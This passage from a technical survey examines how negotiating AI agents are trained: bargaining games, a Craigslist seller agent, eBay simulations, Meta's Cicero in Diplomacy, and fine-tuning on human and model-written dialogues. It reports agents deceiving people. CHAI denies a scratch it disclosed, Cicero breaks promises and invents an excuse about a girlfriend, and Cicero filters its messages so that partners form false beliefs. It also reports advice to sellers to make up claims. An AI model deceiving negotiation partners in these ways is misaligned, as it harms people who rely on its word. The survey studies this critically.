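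The buyer pays for any increase in price. In the published examples, one buyer paid an uncoached seller $8,700 for a used Toyota, and another paid a coached seller $10,750, with a roof rack included. Buyers who would have reached a deal anyway pay more with the coach, but buyers as a group may not have lost, because more of them got a deal. If a failed negotiation is counted as paying the listing price, buyers saved an average of 0.51 of the gap between the listing price and their target without the coach (0.66 × 0.78) and 0.54 with it (0.83 × 0.65).

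Some of the coach's advice also encouraged sellers to make things up. It told the Toyota seller to talk about personal experience, and the seller, a worker playing a role, wrote "I always took great care of the truck". The fixed tips suggested telling buyers that a husband or wife wouldn't allow a lower price. Sellers often copied the coach's example sentences almost word for word. In a real sale, though, a human seller would know whether such a claim was true and could leave it out if it wasn't.

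## Practising against an imitation of people

Zhou and colleagues could test their coach with a few hundred human negotiations. Reward training takes thousands of them, so agents usually practise against a simulated partner. *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, a 2023 study led by Kushal Chawla, who also led the campsite study, argues that this partner accepts deals people would refuse, so the agent doesn't learn to compromise.

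### A partner that settles for 0 points

About 80% of the transcripts of the item-dividing game end in agreement, and a model trained on them tends to agree whatever the deal is worth. An agent that practises against this model can do well by repeating the same demand.

In one of the researchers' examples, the reward-trained agent and the simulated partner had to divide two books, one hat and three balls. The hat and each ball were worth 2 points to the agent, and each book was worth 1. The hat was worth 7 to the partner, each ball 1 and the books nothing. The agent asked for the balls, the hat and a book. The partner offered the balls and one book, which would have given each side 7 points. The agent replied that it would take the balls and the hat, and the partner wrote "deal". The agent scored 8 and the partner 0.

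The agent gained one point by insisting on the hat, and the partner lost seven. If a refusal would have ended the negotiation, insisting would raise the agent's average score only when the partner gave in more than seven times in eight. The simulated partner may give in that often, but few people would accept a deal worth nothing to them.

The high agreement rate is probably only part of the reason. People in the transcripts usually agreed too, but their deals gave them about 7.5 points on average. The partner in the example kept the hat in one message and gave it away in the next, which looks more like a failure to connect words with item values than generosity. The transcripts also contain few walk-aways to learn from, because most conversations ended before the workers were allowed to leave.

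Lewis et al. (2017) and He et al. (2018) had already reported that their reward-trained agents often failed to reach deals with people.

Practising against a poor imitation of people does more harm in bargaining than in chess. Green and Plunkett (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explain that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can learn a strategy that will hold up against any opponent by playing against itself. But bargainers can both lose by failing to agree, so a strategy that works against one partner may do badly against another.

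Two copies of the standard reward-trained agent negotiated badly with each other. In 388 conversations, they averaged 1.07 points overall and 6.23 in the conversations that ended in a deal, which implies that they agreed only about 17% of the time. In one failed conversation, each agent could have earned 6 points if one had taken the hats and the other the balls, leaving a book worth 2 points to either of them still to settle. They argued until they reached the message limit, and both scored 0.

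Reward training can also make an agent less stubborn. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, it restored deals that the agent had lost through imitation, but reduced the agent's share of the surplus.

### Two rewards and three training partners

The researchers tried two repairs, one to the reward and one to the partner. For the reward, they borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to describe people who care about fairness as well as their own gains. If the agent scores x and its partner y, the agent's reward is

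U = x − a · max(0, y − x) − b · max(0, x − y)

The constant a sets how much the agent's reward falls for each point it scores below the other side, and b sets how much it falls for each point above. With both at 0, the reward is the agent's own score, and the researchers call this agent selfish. For the fair agent, they set both to 0.75, so it loses three quarters of a point for every point of difference between the two sides.

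| Split (agent–partner) | Selfish reward | Fair reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8–0 | 8 | 8 − 0.75 × 8 = 2 |
| 6–6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7–5 | 7 | 7 − 0.75 × 2 = 5.5 |
| 8–6 | 8 | 8 − 0.75 × 2 = 6.5 |
| 3–8 | 3 | 3 − 0.75 × 5 = −0.75 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

Under the fair reward, an agent at an even split lowers its own reward if it takes a point from its partner, but it still gains from points that take nothing from the partner. The fair agent should also prefer no deal to a 3–8 split, while the selfish agent should accept any deal worth more than 0 to it.

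The second repair was to give the agent a tougher partner. The researchers first trained a supervised model on the human transcripts, as Lewis and colleagues had. They then trained a selfish agent and a fair agent against it. Finally, they froze these two agents and trained another selfish agent and another fair one against each. This produced six agents, one for each combination of the two rewards and the three partners (supervised, selfish and fair). All six started from the supervised model and trained for nearly 16,000 conversations, about four times as many as in 2017.

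If a training conversation reached 20 messages, the program counted it as no deal and gave both sides 0. The supervised partner usually gave in before then, so the limit rarely mattered. The selfish partner, which was the standard agent, often did not give in, so an agent training against it had to concede something to score at all.

The limit is a rough substitute for a person who walks out. The selfish partner never leaves early or takes offence, so the agent learns that a stalemate leads to a poor result, but not that people may lose patience after three or four messages.

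The training formula may also affect when the agent concedes. The researchers kept the discount from 2017, under which a word 60 places before the end gets less than 5% of the credit or blame for the outcome. A stalemate after 20 messages would therefore hardly affect the opening demand, and the agent may have learned mainly to give way later in the conversation. Only two conversations between people and the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner were published, which is too few to tell. In one, the agent first asked for items worth 10 points to it and settled for 9. In the other, it gave up its request for a book and took two hats worth the same to it, which left the person with 10 points.

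### The trial with people

The researchers tested the six agents on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each of the 583 participants negotiated once, for a base payment of $2 and a chance at one of fifteen $10 prizes. Better performance and more effort improved the odds, but the prizes were worth only about 26 cents per participant. Participants could walk away after a single turn. After negotiating, they rated their satisfaction with the result and how much they liked their opponent, each from 1 to 5.

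| Reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Walk-aways | Satisfaction | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Supervised (standard recipe) | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% | 3.63 | 2.93 |
| Selfish | Fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% | 3.49 | 3.01 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| Fair | Supervised | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% | 4.24 | 3.87 |
| Fair | Fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% | 4.33 | 3.79 |
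| Fair | Selfish | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% | 4.23 | 3.87 |

Walk-aways count as 0 points. The agents' own scores did not differ significantly, so neither repair clearly made an agent better at earning points for itself. The people gained much more. Those who faced the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner scored about 1.5 points more than those who faced the standard agent.

Training with the selfish partner led the agent to accept slightly less and close more often. It averaged 6.54 points in agreed deals, compared with 6.96 for the standard agent, but it closed 90.3% of its negotiations, compared with 80.2%, so its overall average was higher. The people's average in agreed deals rose from 5.86 to 6.85, more than the agent's fell, so the deals also wasted fewer points.

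The walk-away rates support the idea that soft partners produce stubborn agents. Among the selfish agents, practice against a fair partner gave the highest rate and practice against a selfish one the lowest. (The gap between the fair and supervised partners is only about three walk-aways in each group of 90 to 100 conversations, so it may be chance.)

In one conversation, the agent with the highest rate lost an offer worth 8 points by holding out for 2 more. A book was worth 8 points to it and a hat 2, and it asked for both. The person offered the book in return for the hat and four balls. The agent asked for the book and the hat again, then marked the deal as done although the person hadn't agreed, and the person walked away.

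*Be Selfish, But Wisely* concludes that the selfish agent with a selfish partner performed best, and compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which people who pursue their own interests end up helping others. The evidence that this agent did better than the other two selfish agents is strong, but the evidence that it did better than the three fair agents is weak. Two of the fair agents scored slightly more points for themselves on average, and all three had fewer walk-aways. The selfish agent's advantage was in the two sides' combined score, which was 12.09 points compared with 11.91 for the best fair agent. That difference is well within the margin of error.

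People were also more satisfied with the fair agents and liked them more, although their own scores were highest against the selfish agent with a selfish partner. The researchers attribute the greater satisfaction to higher scores, but scores can't explain why people preferred the fair agents to that one. The effort of bargaining might explain it, since conversations with that agent averaged 6.3 messages, compared with 4.4 to 4.9 for the fair agents and 8.7 for the standard one.

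The fair agents kept some of the supervised model's readiness to agree. When one person asked for two books and a hat, a fair agent answered "deal" and scored 4 points to the person's 8. The books were worth nothing to the person and 2 points each to the agent. If the agent had asked for them, both sides could have scored 8, and its reward would have been 8 instead of 1. A fair reward makes an uneven deal less attractive, but the agent still has to work out from the conversation that a better deal exists.

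The selfish agent with a selfish partner had a different weakness. It asked one person for four hats and a book, although the book was worth nothing to it. The person offered the hats and a ball. The agent replied that it couldn't do that and needed the hats and at least one ball, which the person had just offered. The person agreed, and the agent scored 9. It had apparently learned to refuse and ask again without always checking the offer.

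The researchers didn't test the supervised model with people, so the trial can't show whether any of the six agents improved on plain imitation. In nearly 30% of conversations, the person and the agent entered different final deals, and the researchers worked out by hand what the two had agreed. Without that help, an agent would lose some of its deals. Lewis and colleagues scored mismatched deals as 0, so the two studies' points aren't comparable.

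The researchers suggest that an agent should ideally practise with many kinds of partner and learn to recognize which kind it is facing. They tried to train such an agent, but the training became unstable when the partner changed. Conversations in this game may be too short for an agent to tell what sort of person it is negotiating with.

### Learning from logged sales

Another solution is to train the agent without a simulated partner. Verma and colleagues trained their selling agent, CHAI, on the Craigslist dialogues using offline reinforcement learning, which estimates from existing records how well each reply is likely to turn out. The records already contain the buyers' answers, so no model is needed to generate them.

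CHAI's second network, which scores the candidate replies, learns a value Q(s, a) for sending reply a in situation s. The situation includes the listing, the conversation so far and the latest price. For each recorded reply, training moves this value towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the situation after the buyer's recorded answer, a′ is a possible next reply and γ discounts later rewards. The agent receives the reward r only at the end. For a sale, r is 10 times the sale price divided by the listing price, so a $100 lamp that sells for $80 gives a reward of 8. A rejected offer gives a reward of −20.

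This lets the agent combine the best parts of different sales. Suppose one seller answered a question politely, received an offer of $80 and accepted it, while another seller in a similar position asked for $90 and got it. Likelihood training copies both sellers, but the value network can assign the polite answer nearly 9 points because it led to a position from which a seller could get $90.

But the method cannot try a reply and see what happens. If the network overrates a reply that no seller ever sent, the formula picks it because of that error, and the records contain no buyer's answer to correct the rating. Verma and colleagues therefore limit the choice to messages from their fine-tuned GPT-2 model, with prices between 70% and 100% of the previous offer. They chose this range because it roughly matches what human sellers asked for. One version of CHAI also lowers the value of replies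 that don't appear in the records, but it performed about as well as the others.

In use, CHAI combines five candidate messages with five prices and scores all 25 combinations. It then picks one at random, strongly favoring high scores, because always sending the highest-scoring one made its conversations repetitive. A reply that scores one point higher, which is equivalent to 10% of the listing price, is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked.

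The penalty for a rejected offer has a large effect. Suppose the buyer offers $80 for the lamp, and CHAI can either accept or hold out for $90 and risk rejection. Holding out has the higher expected reward if 9p − 20(1 − p) is more than 8, where p is the chance that the buyer agrees to $90. This requires p to be above about 97%. Without the penalty, p would only have to be above about 89%.

The same pressure to close appeared in tests against a rule-based buyer. An agent rewarded only for price made a sale in 34% of negotiations, and its revenue averaged 29% of the listing price, counting failed sales as 0. With the penalty of 20, the sale rate rose to 66% and average revenue to 51%, and with a larger penalty they rose to 90% and 68%. Each figure comes from only 50 negotiations, but the designers' choice of penalty clearly affected how readily the agent settled.

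Verma and colleagues then tested three versions of CHAI against five simulated buyers. The CHAI versions made a sale in 80% to 89% of negotiations, compared with 33% for the GPT-2 model without the value network. Their average revenue was 65% to 67% of the listing price, compared with 21% for the GPT-2 model. The agent that He and colleagues had trained to prolong conversations earned about as much as CHAI, at 66%. The simulated buyers were versions of He and colleagues' agents, so CHAI was still tested against an imitation of people, although it hadn't been trained against one. In a separate study, 16 volunteers rated CHAI the most human-like of three agents, at 3.5 out of 5.

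CHAI still takes its wording and its range of prices from people. One listing offered a wireless access point for $65 and stated that the price was firm. When a buyer asked whether there was any flexibility, CHAI immediately lowered the price to $52, and it eventually sold the device for $35. It also told the buyer that the device had a small scratch and later denied it. The discount could be explained by the human sellers in the corpus, who often lowered their prices, or by the penalty, which made closing a sale more important. Neither part of CHAI's training rewarded respecting the word "firm", so it could learn to ignore the word without being taught to.

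### Simulated buyers and sellers on eBay

Green and Plunkett kept the simulated partner but trained it on far more records of real sales. They built agents for eBay's Best Offer listings, in which a seller sets a price and a buyer can offer less. Each side can make up to three offers. The records come from *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018), which describes more than 88 million such listings, over 25 million of which involved back-and-forth bargaining.

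Green and Plunkett trained a neural network to predict when buyers arrive, what they offer and how sellers respond, given the listing and the earlier offers. An agent then practised against simulated people whose behaviour was drawn at random from these predictions, and it could bargain with millions of them in a couple of days.

*The Science of the Deal* (Green and Plunkett, 2022) reports that, as a buyer, the agent makes lower opening offers than people do and bargains longer. As a seller, it rejects most first offers, especially generous ones. A buyer who asks for only a small discount is probably willing to pay the full price, and human buyers often pay it after a refusal. Green and Plunkett report that the agent gets better prices than people in both roles and completes more deals.

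This resembles the stubbornness that drove people away in the item-dividing game, but an eBay seller who refuses an offer keeps the item and can wait for another buyer. Suppose a buyer offers $95 for an item listed at $100, and the seller expects to get $80 from a later buyer. Refusing earns more on average if the first buyer then accepts the full price more than 75% of the time. If the seller could get nothing for the item later, the first buyer would have to accept more than 95% of the time.

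The eBay records also contain many more failed negotiations. Freyberger and Larsen estimate in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* that for the median product, 43% of negotiations end without a deal even when one was possible. A network trained on these records should be less agreeable than one trained on a game in which 80% of conversations ended in a deal. The people in the records were also spending their own money or selling their own goods.

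The simulated partner still has human habits that the agent can exploit. Backus and colleagues found that eBay bargainers often split the difference. If a seller asking $100 always answers with the midpoint, an offer of $60 brings the price down to $80, and an offer of $40 brings it down to $70. This may be one reason the agent learned to start low.

The agent's first offer can't be arbitrarily low, however. People never offer $0, so the records don't show how a seller would respond, and the simulated seller might accept. Green and Plunkett limited the agent to offers that are common in the records. With only three offers a side, this keeps most negotiations close to ones that really happened. A free conversation can differ from the recorded ones in many more ways.

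The records also show whether people attached a message to an offer, but not what it said. If friendly messages won buyers a low price and rude ones did not, the simulated seller would sometimes accept an offer that came with a message and sometimes refuse it, apparently at random. The agent therefore can't learn what to write or how to respond to what someone else writes.

Green and Plunkett say the most basic problem is that the simulation may not match the real world. Even an accurate simulation could become outdated if many sellers used such agents. Buyers in the records made generous first offers to human sellers, who often accepted them. If buyers came to expect a refusal, they would have reason to start lower, and sellers could no longer infer as much from a generous offer.

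## Diplomacy: learning from players who lie

Diplomacy is a board game about alliances. Unlike the eBay records, records of Diplomacy games can show both the players' messages and the moves that followed, so researchers can check what players promised against what they did. Some of the promises are lies, because the rules allow lying and a well-timed betrayal can win the game. An agent trained to predict these messages will learn to write lies too, unless its designers prevent it.

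In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 territories called supply centers. A player who controls 18 of them wins outright. All armies and fleets are equally strong, so an attack on a defended territory needs support from another unit, which often belongs to another player. Before each turn, the players exchange private messages in pairs, and then they all submit their orders at the same time. They can promise anything, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises. If England promises to support a German fleet's move into Sweden, Germany has to commit the fleet before finding out whether England kept its word.

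### How often players lie and get caught

For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov, Cheng and colleagues collected 17,289 messages from twelve games of Diplomacy. Players had to mark each message as truthful or as a lie before the chat program would deliver it, and the recipient then marked whether they believed it. A message that mixed truth and lies counted as a lie.

Most players were experienced, having played more than fifty earlier games on average. They earned at least $40 for finishing a game, and the player with the most successful lies won an extra $10. That prize gave them a small reason to lie more than usual, but no player marked more than about 20% of their messages as lies.

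In nine of the games, senders marked 591 of 13,132 messages as lies, or 4.5%. Recipients suspected almost as many, 566, but they were often wrong about which ones. In the two games that the researchers set aside for testing, recipients caught 42 of 207 lies, or about 20%, and the researchers' best lie detector, a neural network, caught 38. The paper's text gives 88.3% as the share of lies that people spot, but this appears to be their accuracy over all messages, most of which were true. A player who believed everything would have scored 91.6% on that measure.

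Many of the lies had little to do with particular moves. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) sorts the lies in this corpus by type and finds that deceptive moves make up less than 1.7% of all messages. Players also lied about friendships, what others had told them, and themselves. In one game, Germany won Austria's trust by inventing a story about having been a Boy Scout in Maine. In another, Italy separately assured each of the remaining players that it would accept a draw. They believed it, and Italy then attacked and eliminated Austria.

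A model that lied as often as human players do would lie in about one message in 22. It would tend to lie in positions where people had lied, whether or not it was about to make the move the lie was meant to hide.

### Labelling messages with the moves they imply

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent that Meta built from a much larger collection. The collection contained 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, of which 40,408 included dialogue. Players exchanged 12.9 million messages in those games.

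The researchers started from a 2.7-billion-parameter language model pretrained on internet text and trained it by maximum likelihood to predict each message. The model's input included the conversation so far, the board, recent orders and the sender's rating on a scale from 1 to 5. During play, they always set the rating to 5 so that the model would write like roughly the best fifth of the players.

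That still only imitates people. To make the messages serve a plan, the researchers trained the model to write from an "intent", a list of moves for the sender and the recipient. Every training message therefore needed a label showing which moves it implied, which the players had not provided.

Labeling a message with the orders that the two players went on to submit fails when someone lies. Suppose England writes "I'll support you into Belgium" and then attacks the recipient. With the attack as the label, the model would learn that a player who plans to attack should offer support. It would learn much the same thing if England had meant the offer and changed its mind an hour later.

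Bakhtin and colleagues trained a separate model to predict orders from conversations, leaving out of its training data the 5% of turns in which a player was most likely to have lied. They found these turns by estimating how likely each one was to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn. For every message in the corpus, the model then predicted which orders would follow if the conversation ended there. To make the predictions fit the message better, they added an invented ending to the conversation in which both players said they had entered their orders. On a small hand-labelled test set, the predicted orders matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

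With these labels, England's false offer becomes an ordinary example of how to offer support. The dialogue model could learn from the liars' wording without learning to say one thing while planning another. The honesty of Cicero's messages then depended mostly on the moves the researchers' planning program gave the model to write about.

### Planning anchored to human play

The planning program has to find good moves and predict what six other people will do. Imitation alone is unreliable for both, partly because the model can pick up misleading links between messages and moves. Reward training alone is also unreliable with human players. In earlier work on Diplomacy without messages, an agent trained by playing against itself was superhuman in a two-player version but did poorly with several human players because it didn't follow their conventions.

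Cicero's planner combines the two. It assumes that each player chooses a policy π, a set of probabilities for the possible moves, to maximize

U = u(π) − λ D(π‖τ)

Here u(π) is the player's expected score under policy π, and τ is the imitation policy, which gives the probability that a person would make each move. D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)) measures how far π diverges from τ. It is 0 when the two are the same and grows when π gives high probability to moves that people rarely make. The weight λ sets how much the divergence reduces the objective.

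Suppose France has promised to support Germany and could attack it instead. In this invented example, people in France's position keep the promise 90% of the time, although attacking leads to a slightly higher expected score. The formula is largest when each move's probability is proportional to τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ), which gives these results:

| Move | People's choice (τ) | Expected score | Choice with λ = 0.1 | Choice with λ = 0.005 |
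|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support Germany | 90% | 0.20 | 88% | 14% |
| Attack Germany | 10% | 0.22 | 12% | 86% |

A player who always attacked would have a divergence of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. At the high weight, the penalty is 0.23 points, far more than the 0.02 that the attack gains. At the low weight, the penalty is about 0.012, so attacking usually gives a net gain.

To predict what other players will do, the planner draws λ from the range 0.001 to 0.3, because some people act as their messages suggest and others take any advantage they can get. The expected scores come from reward training, in which the program played against itself without messages and stayed close to human moves. The planner repeats its calculation many times because the best move for one player depends on what the others do.

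Messages affect the planner through τ, because the imitation model takes the conversation as input. A promise makes the promised move more likely, but the planner still predicts that the other player will break it if the gain is large enough. Cicero has no separate component for detecting lies. In one example, Cicero played France and proposed a truce to England. When England agreed to leave the English Channel if Cicero pulled its fleet back, the planner estimated an 85% chance that England would retreat, and Cicero pulled the fleet back. When England instead asked Cicero to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero kept its fleet on the coast, because moving the armies would have left it too exposed.

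For its own move, Cicero picks the action with the highest value of u(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.003. In the France example, the value is about 0.200 for supporting Germany and 0.213 for attacking. Cicero would therefore attack, as it would whenever attacking gained more than 0.003 × log 9, or about 0.007 points. An average player's score is 0.143, so the promise has only a small effect on the choice. Bakhtin and colleagues similarly write that Cicero preferred to stay consistent with its dialogue when several moves had similar values.

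### From the plan to a message

Cicero reran its planner every time it sent or received a message, then gave the dialogue model planned moves for itself and the recipient. For the recipient, it chose the moves that helped Cicero most, from among those that the recipient might plausibly make and that a person might plausibly suggest. As a result, Cicero didn't ask for favors that nobody would grant.

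The researchers could have given the dialogue model false plans but gave it the real ones, which they say maximizes Cicero's honesty. The real plan covered only the current turn, and an imitation model filled in later turns with the moves people would typically have had in mind.

Two expert players, who were also co-authors, rated messages for 126 situations. They judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version that saw the board but not the plan. They rated 37% and 29% as high quality by human standards. These were messages that no filter had checked yet, and in the real games a series of filters discarded more than half of what the model wrote:

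| Filter | What it removed | How often it acted |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen classifiers trained on corrupted messages | Contradictions, wrong place names and other nonsense | On 53% of messages in tournament games |
| Check against the plan | Messages that made Cicero's planned move look less likely | On 19% of messages in live games |
| Check of the effect on the score | The three worst of eight candidates, when the choice seemed to matter | In about 15% of cases, by design |
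| Word lists and simple rules | Insults, repetition, and talk of private life or earlier games | Insult filter: 0.2% of a sample |

Some of these filters removed habits that the model had copied from people. Players often chat about time zones, previous games and their private lives, so the model did too, although it had no private life. The researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. They also noticed that Cicero called other players "he" too often. In the training data, 75% of the pronouns they searched for were masculine and 1% were feminine.

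Cicero would also have been too quiet if it had only imitated people. The top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. The researchers therefore added rules that made Cicero start conversations, for example when its plan required another player's help.

Cicero filters its messages by their effect on its score, which complicates the claim that it is honest. If Cicero plans to attack Germany and writes to Germany from that plan, it may give the attack away, which the researchers compare to announcing "rock" in rock-paper-scissors. The filter estimates how each candidate message would change the recipient's move and drops the messages that would hurt Cicero's score the most. Germany may then hear only the parts of the plan that are safe to reveal. Germany could end up with a false belief even if every sentence is true, much as the opponent did in Efstathiou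 and Lemon's trading game.

### Results against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It finished in the top 10% of players who played more than one game, and it won an eight-game tournament within the league. Its opponents didn't know they were playing against a program. One mentioned a suspicion in a chat after a game, but no message during the games showed that anyone had noticed.

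Later experiments suggest that this was due more to Cicero's moves than to its messages. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 180 games between copies of Cicero in which only some of the copies could send messages. Copies that could send only information about moves finished with 0.2 more supply centers than copies that sent random messages from old games, a difference within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers. Messages may matter more when the other players are people, but Cicero was less persuasive than its human opponents. When it suggested a move that a person hadn't already planned, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people.

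### Did Cicero lie?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke with. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero may change its plan and not do what it had discussed, but that it doesn't intentionally lie to mislead opponents. A team member added that it only "lied" by accident.

Park and colleagues dispute this in their survey of AI deception, which collects conversations from Cicero's games. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It promised England that it would defend England there, then told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first. The survey also describes a game in which Cicero went offline for about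 ten minutes and, when another player asked where it had been, said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

The excuse about the girlfriend is false, and almost certainly a copied habit, since people make such excuses and the planner deals only with moves. It's the sort of statement the word lists were supposed to catch. The broken promises are harder to classify, because Cicero's design allows for at least three explanations:

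- The message contradicted the plan when Cicero sent it. The experts found that about 7% of unfiltered messages didn't fit the plan. On a small test set, the filter for such messages caught 65% of them.
- The message fitted the plan, and the plan changed later. Cicero had no rule that made it tell the other player, and the filter that protected its score would tend to block a warning.
- The promise concerned a later turn, for which Cicero had no real plan. An imitation model had supplied moves that a person might have had in mind.

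Only the first is close to lying in the usual sense of saying something while planning the opposite, and even then the contradiction would be a fault in the dialogue model, not a move that the planner chose because it would deceive. The second is what the Meta team describes. The third fits neither side's account very well. If Cicero promised an ally peace for the next year, it was repeating the kind of promise people make at that point in a game, and its planner gave almost no weight to keeping it. (This is an inference from the design, since nobody has sorted Cicero's broken promises in this way.)

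Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had agreed on the attack before it reassured England. This is a good argument against the Meta team's general claim, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right. The planner ran again after every message, so the plan could have changed more than once during the conversation. Only a log of Cicero's planned moves at the time of each message would show whether it did.

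The cause makes little difference to England, and Park and colleagues' definition of deception doesn't depend on it. A handful of conversations can show that Cicero misled people, but not how often it did so compared with human players.

Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure this in 24 games between people and several copies of Cicero, which won 20 of the games. They told the players that some opponents were programs, and asked them to mark the lies they told and the lies they suspected. A program also searched the messages for commitments to particular moves, and counted a commitment as broken if the player's final orders didn't include the move.

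| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments | Lies marked by the sender | Lies suspected by the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 53 of 6,960 messages (0.8%) | – | 14.4% |
| A person to Cicero | 63 of 5,151 messages (1.2%) | 273 (5.3%) | – |
| A person to another person | 35 of 2,276 messages (1.5%) | 45 (2.0%) | 7.1% |

The percentages for marked lies are calculated from the counts. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both counts by all the messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to other people and overstates the difference. On either calculation, people lied to Cicero more often than to each other.

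Cicero broke commitments about half as often as people did with each other, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. Their suspicions are weak evidence that it lied, because they recognized only five of the 45 lies that other people told them. By the end of a game, they were also fairly good at identifying the program, and may have distrusted it for that reason. Confused or contradictory messages can also look like lies.

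The count of broken commitments also has problems. In a sample of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments that the program flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. If those error rates were the same for Cicero and for people, the corrected rates would be about 0.5% and 1.1%, so the ranking would stay the same. But the program detects only commitments to particular moves, so it misses false promises of an alliance, which several of Park and colleagues' examples involve. The rates are also per message, not per promise, so a player who rarely promised anything would look reliable.

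The measure also does not separate lying from changing plans, for Cicero or for people. In one game, a human playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as truthful and then moved in. Such cases seem to be common. Experts judged 16 of 1,611 messages from people to be deceptive, but the senders had marked only three of those 16 as lies. The senders had also marked as lies 72 other messages that the experts did not judge deceptive.

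Both sides claim more than the evidence supports. Cicero probably broke fewer promises about specific moves than human players did, and its designers kept it from learning to offer support while planning an attack, as players who lie do. They did much less about promises that extended beyond the current turn.

### Fine-tuning on the turns of players who gained ground

Cicero's designers kept the human messages and changed their labels. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* selects among the messages instead, and has no planner. The study uses games from the same website, and its first step was to have a language model label the messages for eight tactics:

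- discussing moves
- sharing information about other players
- giving reasons
- building rapport
- apologizing
- paying compliments
- sharing personal thoughts
- reassuring the other player

Unlike the taxonomies for haggling and campsite negotiations, this one was designed for Diplomacy.

All eight tactics correlated with gaining supply centers over the year (0.13 to 0.24). As in the campsite negotiations, the tactics may not have caused the gains, since players whose alliance is going well have more to write about and also gain more territory.

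The researchers then compared people with three language models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 negotiation phases, the models read the board and a conversation and replied to the last message. Their mix of tactics differed from the human mix, especially for a model specialized in step-by-step reasoning. The researchers next fine-tuned all three models on 18,420 human turns from phases in which the player gained supply centers.

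Fine-tuning brought all three models modestly closer to the human mix. On one of the study's measures, the model that had been furthest from people shifted by 2.2%, and the one that had been closest shifted by 0.7%. The models moved most towards people in rapport, compliments and apologies, but still differed noticeably in personal thoughts and reassurance.

None of the eight tactics is lying, so, as with the haggling tactics, a model could match the human mix perfectly and be far more or far less honest than people. The researchers also didn't test whether the fine-tuned models win more games. They note that they did not screen the human messages for social bias, toxicity or hate speech, and that the models may have learned these too. (Bakhtin and colleagues found many offensive messages in their own data from the site.)

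Choosing successful phases may also have selected for betrayal. The study doesn't report how many of the chosen turns contained lies, so this is an inference. A player can gain a supply center by taking it from an ally who left it undefended, and the messages before such an attack are likely to be friendly. If players betrayed an ally in 10 of 100 phases and gained ground in eight of those, but gained ground in only 27 of the other 90, betrayals would make up 10% of all phases but 23% (8 of 35) of the successful ones. The selection would also keep lies that worked and discard those that failed.

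The effect could be the opposite if honest cooperation gains more territory than betrayal. Peskov and colleagues' corpus could help settle this because it records both the lies and the state of the game. A researcher could compare how often players lied in seasons when they gained supply centers and in seasons when they didn't.

If successful phases do contain more lies, the fine-tuned models have less protection against copying them than Cicero had. Cicero's dialogue model learned to connect a false offer of support with a plan to give support. The fine-tuned models learned directly from the human replies, so they treat the same offer as an example of a good message to write in that position.

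## Fine-tuning language models on bargaining and persuasion

The fine-tuned Diplomacy models learned from human replies, but many recent negotiating agents learn from dialogues that another language model wrote. A pretrained model doesn't need human transcripts to learn fluent English, but it may still need examples of how to bargain, and it picks up the habits of whoever or whatever supplied them. In one 2026 experiment, imitation made agents firmer and reward training made them softer, the reverse of what happened in 2017. In another, a model trained to persuade people to give money became very easy to persuade to give up its own.

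### Negotiations written by a model

Model-written negotiations are cheap to produce. Their designer knows both sides' reservation prices and can include many cases where no deal makes sense, which human corpora seldom contain. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes earlier uses of such data. In 2023, Ahmad and colleagues mixed human dialogues with ones written by the language model GPT-J, and in 2024, Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on synthetic haggling.

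The bilateral-trade researchers used He and colleagues' Craigslist advertisements, but not the conversations about them. They added 930 products from Amazon and drew random reservation prices for a buyer and a seller. A profitable deal was possible in about 65% of the scenarios. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 then played both buyer and seller.

The agents bargain by issuing commands to make an offer, accept or reject one, send a message, look up past prices, or quit. The seller names the first price, and the negotiation can last up to ten rounds. Because offers are separate from messages, a program can score every negotiation without interpreting English.

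People still influenced these negotiations through the prompt, which contains advice the researchers call expert-crafted. The advice is for the agent to open aggressively, make smaller and smaller concessions, and leave if it can't get an acceptable price.

Each of R1's turns became a training example, with the prompt and earlier turns as input and that turn as the target. Training used the usual likelihood loss. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers deleted R1's private reasoning from the earlier turns but kept it in the target, so the student learned how R1 reasons toward an offer as well as which offers it makes.

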